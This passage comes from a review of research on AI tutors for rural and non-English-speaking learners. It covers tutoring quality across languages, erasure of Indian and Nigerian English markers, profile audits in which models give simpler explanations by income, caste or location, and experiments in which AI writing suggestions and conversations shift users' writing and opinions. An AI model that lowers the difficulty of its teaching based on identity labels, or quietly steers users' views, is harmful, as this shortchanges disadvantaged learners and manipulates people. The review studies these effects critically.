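Companies have replaced nearly all of these models, and newer ones may have narrower language gaps. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a small model to grade tutors' replies on whether they recognise the pupil's mistake, locate it, give useful guidance and make the next step clear. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 83%, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 81%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74%. The top-scoring model is from 2025, so a newer model is not necessarily a better tutor. These averages measure the general quality of the replies and can't show whether it would be as high in Telugu.

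*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, an October 2026 survey of research on AI tutors, still treats it as an open question whether a tutor teaches the same way when the language changes. It calls for tests of this, including whether the tutor still diagnoses mistakes, adapts to the learner and holds back the answer. GPT-4o failed to hold back the answer in Telugu, even though it diagnosed mistakes almost as well as in English.

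### Correcting a pupil's English

Many pupils will ask an AI tutor to correct their writing, and it may remove expressions that are normal in their local variety of English. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, tested this with 1,490 texts: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean English, 89 in Nigerian English and, for comparison, 539 in American English. The texts came from emails (including the Enron and Clinton archives), social media and news articles, and none was a pupil's schoolwork.

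The researchers listed 108 cultural markers (words, polite phrases and grammatical patterns typical of the three non-American varieties). They found 624 instances in the texts and had five small open models rewrite every text. When asked to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53% of the instances. They removed 72% of politeness markers, such as "Respected sir", 56% of grammatical ones, such as "discuss about", and 37% of distinctive words and idioms, such as "do the needful".

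The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 10% per text, is much lower mainly because it appears to include texts that contained no markers. There were only 624 instances in 1,490 texts, so at least 866 texts contained none. The 53% is therefore a better guide to what happens when a marker is present.

Removing a marker sometimes helps the pupil. An examiner may treat "discuss about" as an error, so the pupil could lose marks if the tutor leaves it in. But changing "Respected sir" to "Hello" in a letter to a head teacher could make the pupil seem rude. A good tutor would explain which expressions suit which readers, which a rewritten text alone doesn't do. If the tutor removes "Respected sir" every time, the pupil might also conclude that it is bad English.

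Asking the models to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29% without changing the meaning, according to the study's automatic measure. This measure can miss changes in tone. Some rewrites kept the word "kindly", but it no longer expressed respect for someone senior. Such cases rose from 8% to 23% for Mistral-7B when it received the preservation request.

The test covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for the large models behind popular chatbots. Even among the five tested, the average loss per text ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. Qwen3-8B also strayed furthest from the original meaning, so its low loss probably wasn't simply the result of more careful editing.

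### Weak language skills and narrow content

Poor performance in a language and culturally narrow content are separate harms. Better Telugu training data might stop a tutor from misdiagnosing students' mistakes but still leave it using examples about American shops. Some projects try to address both, including *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which combines language tutoring with teaching about culture in low-resource languages.

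The main studies each measure one of these harms. Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues used some mathematics questions with prices in pounds, and translating these into Telugu does not remove the British context. A model could therefore get full marks without producing any local content. The Nepal study checked for local content but left testing in the Nepali language to later work. A pupil who asks in Nepali for an example from Nepal needs a tutor that can both use the language and provide local content.

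Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, used a test called MultiNRC to separate trouble with language from trouble with cultural reasoning. Native speakers translated questions from other languages into English so that the company could compare a model's answers in both languages. Translation substantially improved performance on mathematics problems with a cultural setting, which suggests that the models had trouble with the original language. On questions that needed cultural reasoning, translation made almost no difference on average.

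A tutor's weak skills in a language can still lead to narrower content by pushing learners towards English. Suppose a Telugu-speaking pupil who also reads some English tries the GPT-4o tutor in both languages. It gives away the answer often in Telugu but rarely in English, so the pupil has a good reason to switch. But switching removes what may be the tutor's only clue to where the pupil lives, so the tutor is more likely to default to American or British content. In history, switching can also remove part of the local account, as with Popov and the radio.

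Switching languages may also make the lesson harder to understand. *Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) had models play both tutor and pupil in 11 languages. The simulated pupils improved most when the hints were in the same language as the question. The paper also cites a UNESCO report that found children understand more and get better results when schools teach them in their mother tongue. Pupils may therefore have to accept worse teaching to learn in the language they know well.

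The pressure to switch to English depends on the language and the task. GPT-4o's tutoring score was 91% in Arabic and 95% in English, a difference few pupils would notice, but the drop in Telugu was obvious. These tests involved no pupils, so they can't show how many would switch. Some might prefer a weaker explanation in their own language, and those who can't read English would be unable to switch.

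## What changes when a model is told that the learner is rural

A chatbot may be given more information about learners than the language of their questions. An operator that serves village schools might state in the system prompt that the pupils live in rural areas, just as Adesua's prompt instructs GPT-4 to answer for pupils in Ghana. A profile audit can test the effect of such a description.

### From single labels to whole profiles

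Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, introduced the design that later audits build on. They described the student to nine models using one of 27 labels at a time, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic". The labels covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income, but not where the student lived. In one task, the model chose from ready-made explanations of a subject at several levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and readability formulas estimated the school grade a reader would need.

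Income and disability affected the difficulty of the material most, though not always in the direction a stereotype would predict. GPT-4o chose harder versions of news articles for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones, but it wrote easier explanations for the disabled students.

The labels changed the content too. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student through two friends trading apples and oranges, and to a high-income student by referring to international business and investments. Fruit is a good way to introduce exchange rates, but the students got different lessons because of their family income. The models also often replied in Spanish to the Hispanic student, although the request was in English.

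Real learners have many characteristics at once, so Gupta and colleagues combined them in the *Compounding Disadvantage* audit. Each of their 100 Indian profiles gives a student's caste, college, location, medium of instruction, school examination board, gender, income and disability. Of these students, 39 are from a metro (a very large city), 24 from a smaller "Tier-2" city and 37 from a rural area. The 100 American profiles use race instead of caste, add the type of school, and leave out the examination board and medium of instruction.

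The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B. In the ranking task, the models picked one of five worked problems of increasing difficulty for each student. In the explanation task, they explained 21 problems from MATH-50, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 50 from JEEBench, a set taken from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. The prompt asked for an explanation that suited the student's experience and prior knowledge, but the student's profile contained no marks or previous answers.

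Three readability formulas then scored each explanation. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 8, which corresponds to eighth grade in the United States. Gupta and colleagues averaged this score with those from two similar formulas. Lengthening every sentence from 15 words to 16 raises the average by about 0.3 of a grade.

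### How much the rural label mattered

Models generally gave more complex explanations to urban Indian students than to rural ones. The gap was largest for Qwen on MATH-50, at about 0.9 of a grade. That corresponds to an effect size (d) of 0.32, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

An effect size, d, is easier to picture as the chance that an explanation picked at random from the first group is more complex than one picked at random from the second. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, this chance is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With no difference between the groups, the chance is 50%.

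| Indian profiles compared | Model and problems | d | Chance that the first group's explanation is more complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and rural | Qwen, MATH-50 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Urban and rural | GPT-4o-mini, JEEBench | 0.15 | 54% |
| Urban and rural | GPT-4o-class models, MATH-50 | 0.10 | 53% |
| High and low income | GPT-4o, MATH-50 | 0.42 | 62% |
| High and low income | GPT-4o-mini, JEEBench | 0.21 | 56% |

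These percentages combine results from different problems, some of which need more complex explanations no matter who asks. If an urban and a rural student asked about the same problem, the urban student would probably get the more complex explanation somewhat more often.

GPT-4o-mini's averages on JEEBench were 11.06 for metro students, 10.79 for those from smaller cities and 10.76 for rural students. The 0.30 gap between metro and rural students is equivalent to about one word per sentence, while the gap between rural students and those from smaller cities is only 0.03. For this model, the metro label seems to raise the average more than the rural label lowers it.

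The evidence is weaker elsewhere. GPT-OSS showed almost no location difference on JEEBench. Gupta and colleagues report that rural Americans got simpler explanations, but the table they cite has no location results for American profiles. Their list of findings that remained significant after correction for multiple testing includes no location gap for GPT-4o-mini on MATH-50.

The significance test also appears to treat every explanation as independent, although the 3,800 explanations for metro and rural students on JEEBench came from only 76 profiles. If the rural profiles included more disabled students, for instance, part of the gap would come from disability. In a separate run that changed one characteristic at a time, there was still a location difference, so such imbalances are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

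### Income, medium of instruction and the widest gap

Income had a stronger and more consistent effect than location. All four models assigned more complex material to high-income students, with effect sizes from 0.21 to 0.81. The largest effect occurred when Qwen played an Indian student choosing between ready-made solutions. On JEEBench, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged 11.11 for high-income Indians and 10.68 for low-income ones. The gap was wider for Americans, whose averages were 11.23 and 10.62.

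The results for medium of instruction are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues report that changing a profile from English-medium to Hindi- or regional-medium lowered the grade level in three models, mainly on MATH-50, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.26. They call medium the largest single influence in India, but these effects are much smaller than the largest income effects.

The paper's account of GPT-4o is inconsistent. In the results section, the effect of a school's language of instruction falls below the threshold for significance. But according to the discussion, English-medium students received 100% of GPT-4o's most complex explanations, and Hindi- or regional-medium students received 100% of its simplest. In the paper's own list of top-scoring explanations, GPT-4o's most complex one for an Indian student went to someone from a Hindi- or regional-medium school, as did Qwen's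 two most complex explanations on MATH-50. The language of instruction could plausibly have a modest effect in some models, but these examples make the 100% claim implausible.

Several disadvantages together can produce a gap larger than the sum of their separate effects. On JEEBench, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 0.34 of a grade more complex for students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering colleges, than for those at state government colleges. Adding the 0.43 gap for income gives 0.77. But Gupta and colleagues report a gap of 1.15 between high-income IIT students and low-income state-college students, apparently for the same model. Each of these two groups probably includes only about ten profiles, so the size of the difference beyond 0.77 is uncertain.

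The gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades. The most marginalised profiles combined several disadvantages, so this figure is a poor estimate of the effect of being rural, which was only 0.3 of a grade for GPT-4o-mini on JEEBench.

### Whether a simpler explanation is a worse one

Readability formulas count words, sentences and syllables or letters, and don't measure whether an explanation is correct. In one of the paper's own examples, Qwen explained a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor to a high-income IIT student from a metro and to a disabled, low-income rural student at a state college. The explanations scored 18.66 and 8.42, a gap of more than ten grades that doesn't show whether either one was correct.

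Both explanations contain the same physics mistake. They find the voltage across the capacitor by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, which gives the wrong figure because the voltages in this kind of circuit peak at different times. The correct voltage is about 173 volts. The first student's explanation still reaches the right answer because the last step doesn't use the faulty figure. The score of 18.66 therefore does not measure whether the student could trust each step.

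The rural student's explanation, however, began by defining a lamp, a capacitor and a phase angle, and reached its 512-token limit before giving the answer. In an ordinary chat, the student could ask the model to continue. But someone preparing for an engineering exam who already knew what a capacitor was would still have to read through definitions that the other student's explanation left out.

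Simpler language can also be good teaching. In the tests on Nepal's curriculum, GPT-4o's answers failed more often because of unclear language than because of irrelevant examples. A student who went to a Hindi-medium school may well prefer shorter English sentences, even when the mathematics is just as hard. The formulas can't distinguish an explanation that uses plainer words from one that leaves out the difficult ideas.

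Gupta and colleagues accept that simpler English may help some students, and make no claim about which level is best for learning. They object that the models inferred ability "from identity rather than evidence". This objection is most convincing for students at IITs, who have passed one of the hardest entrance exams in India, because admission is much better evidence of ability in physics than family income is. IIT students with low or middle incomes and from disadvantaged castes still got JEEBench explanations about 0.9 of a grade simpler than their high-income, privileged-caste peers did.

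However, the prompt asked the models to suit the student's prior knowledge and gave them almost nothing except the student's identity to judge it by. A model that ignored the profile would have disregarded part of the request. The audit therefore shows what these models do when asked to personalise from a profile. They may behave differently when a pupil only mentions a village in passing.

The students in the audit also differ from most rural learners. They attend college and ask in English about advanced mathematics and science, so the results may not carry over to a ten-year-old learning fractions in Telugu. Few learners would type out their caste, income and examination board, but a system prompt could attach a rural label to every pupil in a programme. Weissburg and colleagues point out that models can also infer some characteristics from names, language or a school's postcode.

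### A test of whole conversations

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr et al., 2026) measured teaching instead of readability. It tested five tutors, including GPT-5-mini, on school-level mathematics, physics and chemistry. A small model played a struggling, unmotivated student in grade 8 or 9, with the same instructions throughout. Only the tutor received a description of the student, such as "immigrant" or "from a low-income family". The descriptions covered gender, immigration, first language and family income, but not rural location.

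Another language model judged whether each tutor's turn addressed the student's mistake, held back the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student something to work out and corrected gently. Its judgements agreed closely with those of three human annotators on 180 turns.

For each question, the researchers compared two conversations that differed only in the description, and ranked the differences by size. Their measure, r, is the sum of the ranks where one group scored higher minus the sum where the other did, divided by the total of both. It is 0 if the two sums are equal and 1 or −1 if one group always scores higher. They treat values above 0.10 or below −0.10 as meaningful.

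First language and immigration produced the largest gaps. In physics, the average absolute gap for first language across the five teaching behaviours was 0.281 for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's first-language gap was much smaller in mathematics (0.080) and chemistry (0.072). Its income gap ranged from 0.048 in mathematics to 0.184 in physics.

Ignoring the direction of the gaps makes them look more consistent than they are, because differences that favour opposite groups cannot cancel out. The detailed results include 75 comparisons for first language (five tutors, three subjects and five behaviours) and 75 for income. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in 21 of the first-language comparisons and 12 of the income comparisons. Chance alone would produce about four such results in each set, so some of the differences are probably real, but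 most of the individual comparisons are inconclusive.

The differences also didn't consistently favour one group, which a single measure of disadvantage would miss. In physics, the DeepSeek tutor addressed one language group's mistakes much less often (a gap of 0.63) but broke problems into steps for the same group more often (0.23).

*EduFair-Bench* therefore supports only part of what Gupta and colleagues found. Both studies found that a description of the learner can change the teaching, and that language background has an effect. But *EduFair-Bench* found smaller effects for income than for language and immigration, and no consistent pattern of worse teaching for disadvantaged students. One likely reason is that its tutor was prompted to guide the student towards the answer, without being asked to suit the lesson to the student's background. The studies also used different models and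 measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other.

The teaching also changed when the researchers gave the tutor only the learner's name, such as Michael or Ji-Yoon, without stating a characteristic. The average gap was 0.14 in physics and about 0.07 in the other two subjects. A village or family name that suggests a rural background might have a similar effect, but these audits did not test this.

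Training a model to teach did not solve the problem. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in tutoring had a first-language gap of 0.144 in mathematics, compared with 0.069 for the original model. A developer who improves a tutor's teaching therefore still has to check whether it teaches different pupils equally well.

### Adapting without stereotyping

A tutor given no information about its learners draws examples from its default culture, so a Nepali pupil gets problems about hurricanes and dollars. If the operator adds that the pupils are rural, the tutor might use the monsoon and rupees instead. It might also put goats in every lesson and leave out the harder physics. Weissburg and colleagues ask where accommodation ends and stereotyping begins, but leave the question open. They also cite research linking students' success to having teachers they can relate to, especially for students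 from marginalised groups, so removing all background information has a disadvantage too.

A learner's location helps a tutor choose the setting of an example, because everyone in a Nepali district has the same currency and monsoon. But it is poor evidence of what a particular pupil can do, so the tutor can choose the level of the lesson by setting a problem and looking at the answer.

A rural setting can also become a stereotype. Many village children don't farm, and a girl who wants to be a programmer may not want every percentage problem to involve livestock. Cultural prompting risks similar exaggeration. GPT-4 Turbo's stories about Indian castes show that a model can change the group names without portraying how the groups live. "The pupils use rupees and measure land in ropani" is a safer instruction than "the pupils are rural" because it gives the model facts about their lives rather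 than a type of person.

A pupil can notice a foreign currency in a problem and ask the tutor to change it, but a pupil who gets the easy version of a lesson may never learn that a harder one exists. Gupta and colleagues recommend that tutors offer explanations at several levels and let learners choose. Pupils would then see the harder version, although those with little confidence might still choose the easiest one.

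Evidence from a pupil's own work may reduce a label's influence but doesn't necessarily remove it. The tutors in *EduFair-Bench* could see the student's mistakes, and some gaps for language and immigration remained. None of the three audits has tested a rural label alongside a pupil's work. A researcher could pair "rural" and "metro" with the same ten answers, first all correct and then all wrong, and ask the tutor for the next lesson. If the rural pupil with ten correct answers still got an easier lesson than the metro pupil, the tutor would be relying on the label despite the evidence.

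## Experiments on whether chatbots change how people write, think and learn

A chatbot's culturally narrow answers can narrow a learner's outlook only if the learner absorbs something from them. To test whether people do, researchers give a chatbot or writing assistant to some participants but not others, then compare what the two groups write or believe. Most of these experiments recruit adults online, and few involve anything like a tutor.

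### Writing about Diwali with GPT-4o's suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a model's default culture carries over into people's own writing. This experiment is separate from the one in *Fluent but Foreign*, which had 115 Indian participants. The researchers recruited 60 Indian and 58 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity or public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

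Participants were randomly assigned to write either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4o. The group that saw suggestions had 36 Indians and 29 Americans. The suggestions were continuations of up to ten words, shown in grey text, which writers could accept by pressing a key or ignore by typing on. GPT-4o's instructions included the topic but no country. Even so, the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

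Indian participants took 53% of their final text from the suggestions, and American participants took 42%. The researchers used software to score how similar the texts were in meaning, from −1 to 1. They also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
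| Writer's country guessed correctly, all topics | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Writer's country guessed correctly, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 5 of 36 (13.9%) |

The rise in similarity between the countries had an effect size of 0.44. Texts also became more alike within each country, with effect sizes of 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. Some convergence is expected when everyone gets suggestions from the same model. To find out which group moved towards the other, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote unaided, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who wrote unaided. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (0.12).

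Both effects are small. By the conversion used earlier for the profile audits, a random Indian–American pair would be more alike with suggestions than without about 56% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so the p-values overstate the certainty of the results.

The emails may be the most interesting result, because a request for leave doesn't call for any food, festival or famous person. When people wrote with suggestions, the program's guesses were hardly better than always answering "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries. Stock phrases may be part of the explanation, since office emails are full of them and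 GPT-4o's most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well". Pupils' letters to a head teacher might converge in the same way, even if their accounts of a harvest do not.

### Food and festivals described for outsiders

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the content of texts that Indian participants wrote with and without AI suggestions. One person writing about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". An unaided writer described a Malabar-style biryani made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. With suggestions, biryani had "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice. The aided descriptions are accurate but generic, and they read as if written for people unfamiliar with the subject.

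Some aided texts kept cultural detail. According to the paper, aided texts left out Diwali firecrackers and the regional varieties of biryani, but its own examples of aided texts mention fireworks and Hyderabadi biryani. The aided and unaided examples were also written by different people and chosen as illustrations, so nobody knows what the writer of the aided Diwali text would have written alone.

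The evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices is even weaker. Three of the texts Indians wrote with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food and none of those written without them did, but the proportion choosing Christmas barely changed. The share choosing Indian public figures fell from 54% to 44%, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Most people seem to have kept their own favourites and described them in more generic words.

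The suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indians and about 30% for Americans, with no significant difference between the two. The study's other main claim, that the suggestions helped Americans more, is based on dividing writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, which gives a lower figure to anyone who accepts more of them. Indians edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%). The paper calls this difference highly significant, but the test compared 100 computer-generated resamples of each group, and the spread among those resamples was larger than the difference.

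The participants differed from rural pupils in age and education. Their average age was about 33 in India and 36 in the United States, and 85% of the Indians had a degree. Pupils who are less confident in English might accept more of the suggestions, just as the Indians accepted more than the Americans. But a tutor might influence pupils' writing less than autocomplete does, because autocomplete puts words into the writer's own sentence, while a tutor's explanation leaves the pupil to write the answer. The study also measured only texts, not beliefs, so someone who wrote a bland paragraph about Diwali may still think of the festival as before.

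### From written words to opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) did measure opinions in an older experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

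People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the view its suggestions favoured in any given sentence. A survey straight afterwards found a smaller shift in their opinions. Of those with an assistant favourable to social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant, and 10% of those who agreed with it, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

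The researchers deliberately made GPT-3 one-sided, and raters judged that 86% of its complete sentences supported the assigned view. Ordinary models are given no such instruction, but on some questions they are just as one-sided, as Sarvam-M was on military rule. A tutor that is this one-sided in conversation might have a similar effect.

A follow-up by a team at Cornell University, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, included two experiments with 2,582 people. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position even among people who accepted none of its text. Reading the suggestions may have been enough. The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before or after they wrote, but the warnings did not help. This matters for schools because a warning that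 AI can be biased is probably the easiest advice for a teacher to give.

Conversation is closer to tutoring than autocomplete is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a model for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o changed their agreement with a statement by 2.94 percentage points (41%) more in conversation than in a single written message, which implies shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message.

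Most persuasion experiments use models set up to change people's minds, which tutors usually aren't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no explicit instructions to persuade. The size of the shift depended on the model's stance, with one position moving people about two and a half times as far as the opposite one. A voice tutor on a basic phone could influence callers in this way without anyone intending it.

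Results from Britain or the United States may not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared participants in India, Britain and the United States on public policy, finance and health. Indian participants differed significantly from both other groups in whether their existing beliefs grew stronger, and did so in all three subjects. British and American participants differed from each other only on public policy. The differences between India and the other two countries were less consistent for reversals of belief. Results from Indians online may also not hold in Indian villages.

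### How long the effects last

In the British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate shift produced by GPT-4o remained when the researchers contacted participants again a month later.

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that less of the AI's effect on attitudes lasted. When researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, 14% of the effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another part of the study, people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave more money to a charity than people who talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

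Lessons from a chatbot can also fade. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the United States, India and Singapore with a chatbot that taught much as a tutor does. It showed people a genuine photograph with a false caption, then questioned them about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. Other participants got a written explanation, a set of links or no correction. The experiment tested whether people learned the checking procedure well enough to use it on their own.

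Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. The effect size was 0.097, so a randomly chosen member of the chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time. Neither the explanation nor the links had a significant effect on this skill, but all three treatments made people a little less willing to share false claims.

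A week later, the chatbot group's advantage had gone. Jaidka and colleagues also argue that its members did worse than they otherwise would have, especially in India, but this is less certain. Across the three countries, the chatbot group's decline relative to the control group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). One analysis found a clear decline in India (an effect size of 0.378) using each person's last false claim as the starting point, but the result was weaker when the starting point was the average of all their earlier answers. A test for differences between countries found none.

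The same paper cites two other experiments with a similar pattern. In one, with 894 people in the United States and India, those who got political information from a chatbot felt they had learned more than those who read it as a list, but were worse at spotting misinformation. In the other, 67 people used a chatbot to check news for a month. Their accuracy rose while they had the chatbot, then fell below its starting level within four weeks of losing it. The group was small, but pupils would lose access in much the same way if their school's chatbot contract ended.

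These experiments do not show what years of lessons would do. Repeated small shifts could add up, or pupils could get used to a tutor's habits and discount them. A tutor's default culture might also appear in hundreds of minor examples without ever being the subject of a lesson, unlike an issue discussed directly in a single conversation.

### What people look up

Chatbots might also limit what learners find out by answering exactly the question they ask. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's search terms tended to reflect their existing beliefs. The correlations were weak on assigned topics such as nuclear energy and caffeine, ranging from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink to investigate, although only 8% said they were trying to confirm their beliefs.

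The wording of a query can affect what people conclude from a chatbot's answer. In one experiment, 774 people each read a ChatGPT-3.5 answer to a query that favoured one side, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". The answers were randomly assigned, so later differences in belief must have come from them. The effect sizes were 0.50 for nuclear energy and 0.53 for both gas prices and crime rates, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. A pupil who asks why bought fertiliser is better than manure might therefore form a firmer view than one who asks how they compare, even if the tutor mentions both.

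People may also learn less about a subject from a chatbot than from a web search. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. One of the topics was how to plant a vegetable garden (Price, 2025, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*). Participants who learned from a model's summary reported shallower knowledge than those who followed web links, even when the core facts were the same. They also gave shorter, less original advice, which recipients were less likely to follow. Adding live links to the summary did not solve the problem. The likely reason for the difference is that searchers have to find, compare and combine sources themselves.

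People using a chatbot can also fail to see the range of things they could ask about. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026), people looked for live events with ordinary filters, a chatbot or both. Those who wanted a particular artist or team did equally well with all three options. Those who were just browsing valued their choices less when they had only the chatbot, which did not show a menu of event types. Having both tools was almost as good as having filters alone. Like such a menu, a textbook's table of contents shows pupils topics they may not know to ask about, so it may be worth keeping the book alongside the chatbot.

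Other evidence suggests that chatbots can broaden what people explore and discuss. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's ordinary web use and reported findings consistent with a link between chatbots and more individual exploration. Curious people may be more likely to use chatbots, so this does not prove that chatbots make people curious. An experiment provides stronger evidence that a chatbot can widen a discussion when designed to do so. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot added arguments that nobody had made, and the range of arguments grew even when participants knew the bot was AI.

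For learners whose alternative is one textbook rather than the web, even this shallower knowledge could be a gain.

### Whether unfamiliar examples harm learning

A pupil who is familiar with the monsoon might learn less from an example about Atlantic hurricanes, even if the example does not change the pupil's opinions. None of the experiments above tests this, because none gives similar learners the same lesson with familiar and unfamiliar examples. Research on mathematics problems set in familiar contexts and on culturally relevant teaching addresses the question, but much of it does not involve chatbots.

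Experiments need to measure interest and test scores separately. A percentage problem about the weekly market may make a Nepali pupil more willing to start without making the arithmetic easier. The familiar setting may also free some attention for the arithmetic, or it could distract a pupil who knows that buyers at the market bargain over prices.

If pupils practise percentages using rupees and then take a test that also uses rupees, a higher score may mean only that they found the wording easier. To show that they understand percentages better, an experiment would have to test both groups on new problems in settings that neither had practised with. Marks for local relevance, such as those in the test on Nepal's curriculum, therefore can't be converted into an amount of learning lost, but they do identify answers that might make a pupil's work harder.

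### Rural learners' own views

No known experiment has measured rural learners' viewpoints before and after they used a tutoring chatbot. The claim that these tutors narrow what rural pupils think is therefore inferred from studies of other people doing other tasks, and it could overstate or understate the effect. Rural pupils might trust a tutor more than American adults trust autocomplete, or they might trust it less than they trust their own families.

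The closest studies concern health, gender or everyday advice. A trial in South Africa, *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes*, compared young women's scores on a scale of attitudes to gender relations. *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India* registers a trial that ran from March to September 2026 and was designed to study beliefs as well as knowledge. *Rewiring the Code* (2025), also a registration, describes a school trial of AI role models and pupils' attitudes to gender. Tutoring studies could adapt these designs, for instance by asking pupils before and after a term whose knowledge of the weather they would trust.

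GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* covers people much more like the rural learners discussed here. The charity offered a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda who were also receiving cash grants, and set no limits on what they could ask. As the charity expected, people asked about the programme, spending plans and small businesses, but they soon moved on to other matters, including family conflicts, where a model's values are likely to affect its advice.

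## What trials and field studies in schools have found

School trials compare test scores between pupils who use a chatbot and pupils who don't, while field studies record what happens as learners use one. Five such studies from Africa and India come closer to rural tutoring than most of the persuasion experiments do. Only the Ugandan study had mainly rural learners, and its lessons came from radio teachers rather than a chatbot.

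| Place | Rural? | Language | What taught the learners | Local content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin City, Nigeria | No | English | Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-4 | Opening prompts with southern Nigerian names and customs |
| A network of schools in Ghana | Not stated | Not stated | Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor that uses language models | None described; lessons follow an international framework |
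| Port Loko District, Sierra Leone | Not stated for each school | English, with at least one lesson in Krio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | Teachers learned to put the country and school grade in prompts |
| Delhi, India | No | English, with help for questions in Hindi | GPT-4o-mini with speech software | Conversation topics from pupils' daily lives |
| Lira District, Uganda | Mostly | Leb-lango, English or both | Radio teachers and phone quizzes | A project to preserve farm produce with local materials |

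### Test scores in three African trials

The Nigerian trial, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), tested a six-week after-school English course in Edo State in 2024. A lottery decided places among 1,328 applicants, typically aged 15, from nine state schools with computer labs. Pairs of pupils shared a computer for up to two 90-minute sessions a week. Their teacher gave them an opening prompt on a national curriculum topic, then checked that they stayed on task as they chatted freely with Copilot.

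Pupils who won a place on the course scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those who did not on a written multiple-choice test that included questions about AI and digital skills. The gain was 0.24 on the English questions, the main target of the course, and 0.21 on the schools' own English exam, which covered more than the course had taught.

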